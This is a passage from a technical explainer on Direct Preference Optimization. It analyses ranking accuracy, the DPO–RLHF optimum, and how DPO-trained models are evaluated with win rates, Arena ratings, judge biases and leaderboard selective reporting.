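RLHF has the same optimum. In the worked example, if 80% of raters prefer the chosen answer, the second term is 13.9. This is less than the reference model's 18, so the ideal policy still favours the rejected answer by 4.1. At 90% the term is 22.0, and the ideal policy favours the chosen answer by 4.0. The ranking changes at $\alpha=\sigma(\beta c)$, here 85.8%. This matches the loss threshold, since $-\log 0.858=0.153$.

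The boundary depends on $\beta$, although reward accuracy for a given model does not. With $\beta=0.05$, a 71% majority would be enough to correct this pair, but the raters would have to be nearly unanimous with $\beta=0.5$.

Chen and colleagues define the idealised ranking accuracy as the share of pairs that the ideal policy ranks correctly. The difference between this and a model's measured accuracy is what they call the alignment gap. They computed both on the Alpaca Farm validation set, using its four votes per pair. Since they did not know $\beta$ for every model, they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The table uses the median result, in per cent:

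| Model | Measured | Ideal | Gap | Measured, length-normalised | Ideal, length-normalised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42 | 99 | 57 | 54 | 98 | 44 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42 | 99 | 57 | 53 | 97 | 44 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40 | 93 | 53 | 54 | 73 | 19 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40 | 99 | 59 | 53 | 97 | 44 |

The gaps run from 19 to 59 points, but there are several reasons to doubt their size. One is that when all four raters agreed, Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to about 99.9%, because a value of 100% would make the formula infinite. Four votes can't support so high a figure, since four raters will all choose the same answer about half the time even if only 85% of people prefer it. With $\beta=0.1$, a 99.9% preference can overcome a $c$ of 69, while a true 85% preference can overcome only 17.

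The ideal accuracies without length normalisation also don't seem to follow from the formula. At $\beta=10$, even a 99.9% preference shifts the log-ratio by only 0.69, so the ideal policy should rank pairs almost exactly as the reference model does. Zephyr's reference model ranks 41.5% of pairs correctly, but the lowest ideal accuracy for Zephyr across the five values of $\beta$ is 90%. For both figures to hold, nearly half of all pairs would need reference log-probabilities within 0.69 of each other, which is less than a typical token contributes.

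The length-normalised figures put per-token averages into a formula derived for totals, so they describe the optimum of a length-normalised form of DPO, which the developers did not necessarily use. The measured accuracies don't depend on any of this, and they are still low. A perfectly trained model with a moderate $\beta$ should do better than its reference model, but the data don't establish by how much.

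### Rankings during training

Chen and colleagues also followed individual pairs through training. They fine-tuned GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, then ran DPO on HH-RLHF with three random seeds per model. The two smaller models trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and Llama 2 for one. At intervals, they took 1,000 training pairs and sorted them by whether the reference model and the current policy each ranked them correctly.

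In the Pythia run presented in most detail, the loss fell and reward margins grew throughout, except on pairs that the model had gone from ranking correctly to ranking incorrectly. But at the lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop training, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that were ranked incorrectly at the start. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was already overfitting. Most of the pairs that the best checkpoint ranked correctly were pairs that the reference model had also ranked correctly.

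Label noise explains some of the wrong rankings that DPO leaves uncorrected, because a good model should not learn mistaken labels, but it is unlikely to explain most of them. Accuracy on this kind of data has an estimated ceiling of 60% to 70%, which implies that 30% to 40% of labels are wrong or arbitrary. The reference models rank HH-RLHF pairs at close to chance, so bad labels should be about as common among the misranked pairs as elsewhere.

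The experiment covers three old, fairly small models and one training dataset. Chen and colleagues expect the result to carry over to other datasets because the theorem applies to them, but the theorem only specifies how far the loss must fall on each pair. How far it does fall depends on the model, the data and the length of training.

More recently, Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for one epoch on UltraFeedback with $\beta=0.01$, and the model reached a likelihood ranking accuracy of 55.9% on held-out pairs. The model is larger and newer than those Chen and colleagues tested, and the data are different, but the accuracy is still below 60%, as they found for open models on most common datasets. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen answers raised the accuracy only to 56.3%.

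Changing the role of the reference model had more effect. Yuan and colleagues' method, HyPO, sets $c$ to zero wherever the reference model prefers the rejected answer and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. With $\beta=0.1$, the pair in the worked example would start with a gradient weight of 0.86 instead of 0.5, and the weight would not fall to 0.5 until the ranking flipped. In a comparison with identical settings, HyPO reached 60.4%. The gain is modest, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when a label is wrong and the reference model ranks the pair correctly, HyPO pushes harder towards the mistake than DPO does.

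### Whether likelihood order is the right test

Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is badly formulated for producing high ranking accuracy. This is a weakness only if likelihood order matters, and they argue that it does because users sample from the policy.

The main objection is that DPO's loss is a Bradley-Terry loss on the implicit reward, not a measure of likelihood order. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that such a loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over the compared pairs, of the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the one the model predicts. If the true preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the model can represent them, the loss is lowest when every predicted probability is correct, which for DPO means that every reward margin is correct.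 If 80% of raters prefer the chosen answer in the worked example, the correct margin is 1.39. A policy that reaches this margin has learned everything the labels contain about that pair, but it still ranks the two answers wrongly by likelihood.

The implicit reward and the likelihood often rank answers differently in practice. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a variant of DPO without a reference model, reports that in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly, the chosen answer had a lower average log-likelihood per token than the rejected one. A model can therefore have a likelihood ranking accuracy near 50% and a much higher reward accuracy, so the low likelihood accuracy doesn't by itself show that training failed.

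The argument from sampling is also weaker than it appears, at least for long answers. A model can give "You're welcome." a higher probability than any particular paragraph about VPNs and still write advice most of the time, because the probabilities of a vast number of possible paragraphs add up. Correcting that pair would mean making a two-word reply less likely than one specific long text, which no user would notice or want. Chen and colleagues themselves observe that the hardest pairs to learn are much longer than the easy ones. In the worked example, the policy will almost never write either answer word for word, but training has made the odds between them about 3,000 times more favourable to the chosen answer than under the reference model.

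The order of likelihoods matters more when the possible answers are few or short. In the earlier toy case with two possible answers and $\beta=1$, the policy had exactly the right reward margin but still wrote the worse answer most of the time. Yes-or-no answers and stock refusals are closer to this case than essays are, so for them a low ranking accuracy by likelihood is a warning that the policy may often write the worse answer.

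Some newer methods use likelihood order as a training signal. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty on the reference model's most predictable answer, but only while the policy gives the rejected answer a higher likelihood than the chosen one. HyPO raised ranking accuracy and also raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 24.3% to 28.8%, which is some evidence that this kind of signal is useful. But HyPO also reduces the reference model's influence on about half the data, and that alone could change what the model writes. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together only early in training.

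### Whether DPO and RLHF still agree

Yang and colleagues reach the same boundary from the side of the reward. They show that the policy that is optimal for RLHF prefers the chosen answer only if

$$c<\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

They also use the term "undesirable solution space" for the region where a policy has improved on the reference model but still ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one. The policy in the worked example is in this region because it moved from −18 to −10, which is still below zero.

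Their measurements suggest that the problem is common. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta=0.1$, the condition failed on 45.5% of preference pairs. The reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the right-hand side of the inequality averaged only 0.20. That average implies a mean reward difference of 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry is a preference of 50.5%, or almost no preference. If 80% of raters agreed on a typical pair, the right-hand side would be 13.9, and the condition would fail on about a third of pairs, assuming the log-ratios are roughly normally distributed. The failure rate is large in both cases, but it depends heavily on the scale of the reward.

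Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the condition holds for every pair, but their proof doesn't fully support this. They take a pair on which the condition fails, raise the policy's log-ratio slightly above RLHF's optimum and show that the DPO loss falls. The same step works on any pair whose label always favours the same answer, including pairs that satisfy the condition, because the loss on such a pair keeps falling however large the margin gets. If the labels occur in Bradley-Terry proportions, so that a pair with an 80% preference carries the opposite label 20% of the time, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whether or not the condition holds. They accept in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO also works whether or not it holds. The condition is better read as showing where both methods would still prefer the rejected answer even if trained perfectly.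 For RLHF, Yang and colleagues describe this outcome as the optimal compromise between the reward and the KL penalty.

The researchers' most direct test was to damage the reference model on purpose. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the remaining pairs without changing the labels. The damaged models preferred the rejected answer on 53% to 60% of pairs. After DPO, length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were between 15.5% and 17.2%. The researchers' own method, which adds a margin that the policy must exceed on each pair, reached 24.3% to 27.6% from the same starting points.

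Both methods started from the same corrupted models, so the difference of 8 to 12 points comes from the loss function. These results don't show how much the corruption itself lowered DPO's scores, because a different judge scored the main DPO result, which used an uncorrupted reference model. DPO's scores also didn't fall steadily as corruption increased, since the model with 40% corruption did slightly better than the one with 30%.

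## How to measure the quality of generated answers

A win rate depends on the prompts, the baseline, the sampling settings and the judge, so a published win rate should come with all four.

### The procedure

1. Choose prompts that resemble the intended use, and remove any that also appear in the SFT or preference data, including close paraphrases.
2. Choose a baseline. To find out what DPO added, use the checkpoint from which it started. To compare with other people's models, use the baseline that a public benchmark prescribes.
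3. Fix the decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities.
4. Generate an answer to every prompt with both models.
5. Show the judge each pair of answers without the models' names, once in each order.
6. Count a win as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. Average the two orders for each prompt, then average over prompts.

Decoding settings can affect quality scores but are easy to overlook. *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several improvements to DPO, uses the same settings for every model on AlpacaEval 2: at most 4,096 new tokens, a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.1. A top-p of 0.1 limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches 10%. Often that set contains only one token, so the output is nearly deterministic. A model that does well under these settings may still ramble in a product that uses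 a higher temperature or top-p. The token limit can also affect scores, because a judge will usually mark down an answer that stops mid-sentence.

The error formula for ranking accuracy also applies to win rates. A win rate of 55% on 500 prompts has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so it only just excludes a tie. Judging each pair of answers in both orders produces 1,000 verdicts, but the two verdicts for each prompt aren't independent, so any resampling should keep them together.

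The judge can be a person, a language model or an explicit reward model, and a metric's name doesn't always make clear which. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, report "gold reward accuracy", the share of prompts on which a pretrained reward model scores the aligned model's answer above the SFT model's. This is a win rate, although the name suggests a ranking score. They also trained each model only once, as many studies do, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

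### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

A win rate against one baseline doesn't measure how a model would do against others. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, addresses this by pooling comparisons among many models. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

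Raw win rates would be unfair here, because some models face stronger opponents. The operators instead fit the Bradley-Terry model, this time with one hidden score per model and not per answer. Each vote becomes a row in a logistic regression, with +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others, and the fitted coefficients are the models' strengths. Votes on pairs that the site shows often get less weight. The operators then rescale the coefficients to the Elo scale familiar from chess, on which

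$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}.$$

A 55% win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of $400\log_{10}(0.55/0.45)\approx 35$ points. Given the margin of error for 500 prompts, the lead could be anywhere from 4 to 66 points.

A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie wholly above its own, so several models can share a rank. In the example for *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source rating code, the top model has a rating of 1,124, plus or minus about 6.5 points. That margin is equivalent to less than one percentage point of win rate, but achieving it takes a public dataset of about 140,000 votes. Few developers can collect that many votes for every checkpoint, so most use a judge model.

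### Three automatic benchmarks

AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench are the tests that DPO papers have cited most.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 instructions typical of a chatbot demo | 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena | 80 two-turn questions |
| Baseline | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023) | none |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 |
| Score | average probability that the judge prefers the model, corrected for length | win rate based on a five-point preference scale, both orders | average grade from 1 to 10 |
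| Model pairs separated | 83.2% | 87.4% | 22.6% |

AlpacaEval originally had no correction for length, and models could raise their scores by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m\text{ preferred to }b)=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{sd}}+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

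The first term is the difference in strength between the model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The second is the effect of the difference in length, which levels off for large differences, and the third accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all the instructions with the second term set to zero. It estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The win rate of GPT-4's June 2023 version, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% with this correction. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

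Li, Chiang and colleagues built Arena-Hard from 200,000 Arena prompts (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). They grouped the prompts into 4,000 topics and had a language model count how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. They discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and drew two from each of 250 good topics. The judge writes its own solution before comparing the two answers. Strong preferences count for more than weak ones, so an Arena-Hard score isn't a simple win rate or on the same scale as an AlpacaEval score.

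MT-Bench tests multi-turn conversation and instruction following (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, 2024), and its judge normally grades each answer on its own. In Li and colleagues' comparison of 20 leading models, its ranking matched Chatbot Arena's fairly well, with a rank correlation of 90%. But its confidence intervals overlapped for more than three quarters of the model pairs, as the last row of the table implies. A benchmark can therefore get the broad order right but not help a DPO developer choose between two similar checkpoints, which is usually the choice they need to make.

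### Which tests are still informative in 2026

A win rate is most sensitive to improvement near 50%. An improvement of 35 Elo points raises a win rate of 50% to 55%, but raises one of 95% only to 95.9%, a gain smaller than the standard error on 500 prompts. Win rates near zero are also less sensitive. A test can therefore be saturated for one model and still be useful for another.

AlpacaEval 2 and the first Arena-Hard are still informative for small research models. Recent papers on DPO with 8-billion-parameter models report scores of about 15% to 35% on them, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement. Both benchmarks are poor tests of the strongest models, because their baselines date from 2023 and the judge is now much weaker than the models it would assess. MT-Bench was already failing to separate leading models in 2024 and is now useful mainly for comparison with old results.

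According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, version 2.0 of Arena-Hard has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. Those judges are now dated too, so an evaluator may do better to keep the prompts and replace the judge and the baseline with newer models. Scores from before and after such a change aren't comparable, so the evaluator has to rerun the test on older models.

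Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, avoids a fixed baseline because it keeps adding new models. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records the addition of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 to the text ranking in September 2026. Its Expert ranking, introduced in November 2025, uses only the most demanding 5.5% of prompts, whereas its older "hard" category includes about a third. Since June 2026 it has also ranked agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, using both votes and signals such as retries and user disapproval. Scale AI runs a rival ranking based on human votes, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes corrections for length, formatting and loading time.

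### Biases in the judge

The simplest way to measure a judge's bias toward long answers is to have it score one model's answers at different lengths. Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and its uncorrected win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. With length control, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. Some of the remaining difference may reflect quality, since a very short answer can omit something useful, but length control still leaves room for manipulation. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the length-controlled win rate of a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B model varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to write, a difference as large as many published improvements. DPO can reward length for its own sake, so evaluators should report the average answer length along with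 both the raw and the corrected win rates.

Human voters also favour longer answers and, less strongly, formatted ones. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added differences in length and formatting to Chatbot Arena's rating regression. The coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalised features have a standard deviation of one, an answer that is relatively longer by one standard deviation would win about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models, a lead of 43 Elo points. After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emoji and emotional tone.

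Li and colleagues applied the same correction to Arena-Hard. Without it, an instruction to give more detail raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 44.5 to 53.5. With the correction, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the normal version's 41.7. Such corrections rely on observed correlations, so if longer answers are also more often correct, the regression will wrongly attribute some of that correctness to length, a limitation that LMSYS acknowledges.

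A judge may favour an answer because of its position. Suppose a judge compares two equally good models and chooses the first answer 60% of the time. A model would score 60% if its answers always came first and 40% if they always came second. Averaging both orders gives the correct 50%, which is why Arena-Hard runs every comparison twice. AlpacaEval randomises the order instead, which removes the bias on average but adds some noise. The size of the bias differs between judges, so it is useful to record how often swapping the answers changes the verdict. In May 2026 Arena reported that human voters were biased too, favouring the left-hand answer in comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, and it added a term to its regression to account for this.

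A model used as a judge may favour its own outputs. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did, and Anthropic's lower. To counter this, they combined judges from different developers. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 93.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 95.2% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 96.5% with both. It was only 70.5% with Llama 3 70B, so a weak judge may distort the rankings more than a biased one.

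A model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels can score higher on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, without writing answers that people prefer. A judge from a developer that had no part in labelling the training data is a useful check on this.

Human judges also become harder to please over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. Comparisons are therefore safer than grades when evaluations are months apart. If grades are necessary, the evaluator can include some unchanged models in every round and subtract the drift in their scores.

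### Selective reporting on leaderboards

A leaderboard with a sound method can still mislead if developers choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many variants of a model privately and publish only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the lead-up to its Llama 4 release. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

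To measure the advantage, researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling the operators. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the 32-billion-parameter model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine in between.

Arena replied that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes the best of several scores benefits from that noise. An interval of 21 points either way implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical models would then score, on average, about 21 points above its true rating. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and points out that the gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive after release. The two figures are roughly consistent, since more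 votes mean less noise.

Singh and colleagues' larger figures are less reliable. Their paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objects that any such number depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. It also argues that helping companies find their best model is useful. This argument is fair if voters' preferences match what users need, but weaker if a variant wins because of its style.

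The published model may also differ from the one that people voted on. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the public version separately.

The two sides also disagree about training data. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from 0% to 70% lifted the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9% but had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena replies that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts scored by a judge model, so the result doesn't apply to its live votes. The result still matters to people who use Arena-Hard, who should check whether the training data included Arena conversations.

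Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the score of a model that was tested anonymously is now "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after its release. Any provider may still test several variants and receive the results privately, as long as there is capacity. New votes correct an inflated score, but the public still never learns how the discarded variants did, which is Willison's objection.

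### Tasks with checkable answers

Software can score some tasks without a judge. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, run a program against tests, or check whether a reply has fewer than 100 words. Well-known benchmarks of this kind are GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and IFEval (verifiable instructions), although the strongest models now solve nearly all of the first two. The score is the share of tasks solved, averaged over several samples per task when decoding is random.

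Checkable tasks are the better choice when an answer can be fluent and wrong, because a judge may miss the mistake or reward a confident tone. They can also show whether DPO has damaged the model's existing skills. The first DPO run on Instella-MoE made that model less accurate, and a win rate on casual chat might not have revealed the drop. Essays and advice usually have no single right answer, so a judge is unavoidable.

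Evaluators can sometimes make part of a preference test checkable. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that the right length is undefined for many prompts, and proposes stating a limit in the prompt. Evaluators can then count violations exactly, and the judge no longer has to decide whether a longer answer is better.

The questions and solutions in public tasks may have leaked into training data. Benchmarks such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench add new questions over time to reduce this risk. A leak in pretraining matters less in a comparison of a model before and after DPO, since both versions were pretrained on the same text.

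Testing safety requires separate prompts, because ordinary chat contains few harmful requests. An automatic filter flagged only about 3% of requests in Chiang and colleagues' Arena data as unsafe. A safety test should include both requests that the model ought to refuse and harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. If the test included only one kind, a model could get a perfect score by refusing every request or by refusing none.

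The two results should be reported separately rather than averaged. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and 40% of the harmless look-alikes, while model B refuses 92% and 5%. Which model is preferable depends on how much damage a harmful answer could do and how often people ask harmless questions of this kind. Reporting both rates is particularly important for DPO, because preference pairs that mostly reward refusal could teach a model to react to alarming words rather than actual danger. An ordinary win rate is a poor substitute, because a judge may prefer an answer that helps with a harmful request over a polite refusal.

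### How tuning and task difficulty change a comparison

Even with a good judge, a comparison of training methods can give the wrong result if one method gets better settings than another. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) used the same procedure to compare DPO with seven related methods. They started each method from an SFT model and tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for each.

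The methods fall into two types. Pairwise losses, including DPO's, depend only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Pointwise losses separately raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected answer's. The table gives win rates in per cent for each method at its best settings. The first test is summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the second is Arena-Hard with an 8-billion-parameter one.

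| Method | Type | Summaries (3B) | Arena-Hard (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

Tuning had a large effect on win rates. ASFT and ORPO originally had no $\beta$ parameter. Adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on summaries by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. Comparing a tuned DPO with the original ASFT would have shown a gap of about 47 points, whereas the gap in the table, where both are tuned, is only 4.

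The training stages mattered too. In a separate experiment with the 8B model, the original ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in one step, had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 23.4% for DPO. Running SFT first and then training with only the preference part of ORPO's loss raised its win rate to 24.1%. That is slightly better than DPO, but the differences are small enough that the ranking depends on the metric. DPO led by 20.0% to 17.8% without length control, and it also led on Arena-Hard.

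Task difficulty determines whether pairwise and pointwise methods show a difference in quality. On summaries, the scores of the two types are mixed together, and all methods except ASFT are within the margin of error of about 2.5 points. On Arena-Hard with the 8B model, every pairwise method beats every pointwise one. If type made no difference, the probability of this result would be 1 in 70, because there are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, but the results were mixed for the 3B model trained on the same broad instruction data as the 8B model.

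Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity to shift the scores of all answers to a prompt together, without changing their order. They suggest this matters little on easy tasks, where the model has capacity to spare, or on very hard ones, where it has too little with either type of loss. The win-rate scale may explain part of the pattern more simply. DPO's lead over NCA on Arena-Hard, 19.0% against 15.1%, is worth about 48 Elo points. Near a win rate of 91%, the same Elo lead would be only 2.5 percentage points, which could easily go undetected in a test with 500 prompts. Methods are therefore best compared using a baseline that puts their win rates near the middle of the scale.

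Thorough tuning raises the same problem as private variants on a leaderboard. With at least 24 settings per method, the best score is partly luck if the same prompts are used to choose the setting and to report the result. Gorbatovski and colleagues checked this by averaging each method's three best settings, and with the 8B model every pairwise method still came out ahead on AlpacaEval 2. A cleaner solution is to tune on one set of prompts and report the win rate on another.

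## Why neither score can stand in for the other

A DPO-trained model can rank answers almost perfectly without being able to write a correct one. Razin and colleagues showed this with Hamiltonian cycles. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the edges that visits every vertex once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route is quick, because one only has to confirm that every step follows an edge. Finding a Hamiltonian cycle in a large graph is, as far as anyone knows, much harder.

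### Ranking without generating

Each prompt in the experiment listed the 10 vertices and all the edges of a graph. The chosen answer was an ordering of the vertices that forms a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected answer was an ordering that does not. To ensure every graph had a Hamiltonian cycle, Razin and colleagues started with a random one and added each other possible edge with 20% probability. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on 1,000 such pairs for 15 epochs with $\beta=0.01$. They call the result an implicit reward model, but they trained it with the DPO loss.

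The trained policy's reward accuracy was 100% on the training pairs and 99.3% on 200 new ones, averaged over three random seeds. An explicit reward model built on the same base scored 98.0%. The policy then generated one sampled answer for each of the 1,200 graphs, and none was a Hamiltonian cycle. Graphs with 8 or 12 vertices, other edge densities and other values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

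Ranking the two answers is easier than generating a correct one. A graph of this kind has about 17 edges among 45 pairs of vertices. If the rejected orderings were random, each contained about six steps between unconnected vertices, so even a rough estimate of which vertices are connected would be enough to tell the two answers apart. A generated answer has to get all ten steps right, and a model that got each step right half the time would succeed only about once in 1,000 attempts. The test also can't distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that rarely does, because the true success rate could be as high as 0.25% even with no successes in 1,200 attempts.

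Razin and colleagues also proved that learning to verify does not require learning to generate. They call a reward a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. Let $q$ be the probability that the reference model answers a prompt correctly. One policy whose implicit reward is such a verifier takes the reference model's distribution, multiplies the probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and rescales the total to one. Its chance of answering correctly is

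$$\pi(\text{correct}\mid x)=\frac{q\,e^{\delta/\beta}}{1-q+q\,e^{\delta/\beta}}\;\le\;q\,e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

With $\delta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor $e^{\delta/\beta}$ is about 148. If the reference model solves one problem in a million, this policy solves about one in 6,700, yet it ranks every possible pair correctly. A corollary shows that if the reference model's success rate falls faster than any inverse polynomial in prompt length, the success rate of a policy that ranks every pair correctly can too.

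Ranking every possible answer correctly improves generation, because any verifier with margin $\delta$ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$. But the starting odds may be very small, and no test covers every possible answer.

The theorem proves only that such policies exist, but the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce similar ones. Implicit reward models often rank worse than explicit ones, and Razin and colleagues use both results to reject the explanation that implicit models must learn to generate as well as to rank. They instead attribute the gap to these models' dependence on exact wording, which also lowers their accuracy on paraphrased answers.

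### Better writing with worse ranking

A policy can also write better answers than other policies but rank existing answers less accurately, as Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*.

The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on human preference data and treated its preferences as the truth. They used this "golden preference model" to relabel four datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. They then trained some 770-million-parameter T5 policies offline, directly on the relabelled pairs, and others online. For the online policies, they first trained a separate preference model on the same pairs. Throughout training, the policy generated two answers to each prompt, and this preference model selected the better one. To evaluate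 the trained policies, the researchers used the golden model to compare their answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed, strong policy.

Both methods used the IPO loss, a squared-error alternative to the DPO loss. Tang and colleagues expect the findings to carry over to DPO to some extent, because both losses depend on the same difference of log-ratios and earlier work had found that they perform similarly. But they did not repeat the experiment with DPO.

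At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best results were higher on all four tasks. But they were much worse at ranking the relabelled pairs, with accuracy around 50% or slightly below, compared with 60% to 70% for the offline policies. This is reward accuracy, because the score subtracts the SFT model's log-probabilities. The offline policies also had an advantage because they had trained on these pairs.

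Because of that advantage, the comparison between online and offline policies doesn't show that better ranking harms writing, and Tang and colleagues warn against reading it that way. The offline runs alone are more informative. Accuracy had little correlation with win rate among them, and the researchers conclude that raising a policy's accuracy on the preference dataset is unlikely to improve its answers much. They could have missed a moderate correlation, though, because they estimated each accuracy from 256 pairs, with a margin of error of about 6 points, and the accuracies spanned only about 20 points.

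None of the policies, including the online ones, ranked pairs of their own answers significantly better than chance, so all of them were probably far from the theoretical optimum. This is a hard test, however, because two answers from the same model are often about equally good.

Accuracy did matter for the separate preference model that supervised the online policies. That model reached 70% to 90% accuracy on its training pairs, while an offline policy of the same size peaked at about 70%.

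### How the scores part during training

Chen and colleagues tracked both ranking and generation during a DPO run, but they measured likelihood ranking accuracy, so their result does not directly test Tang and colleagues' finding. They took checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B during one epoch of training on HH-RLHF. At each checkpoint, GPT-4 compared the model's answers to 500 training prompts with a baseline's.

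Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while accuracy kept rising. The loss on held-out pairs was still falling then, so this was not overfitting in the usual sense. A developer who watched only that loss and the ranking accuracy would have trained past the checkpoint with the highest win rate.

A second experiment varied the influence of the reference model. Chen and colleagues multiplied its log-ratio by a constant $\gamma$:

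$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m+\gamma c)\big).$$

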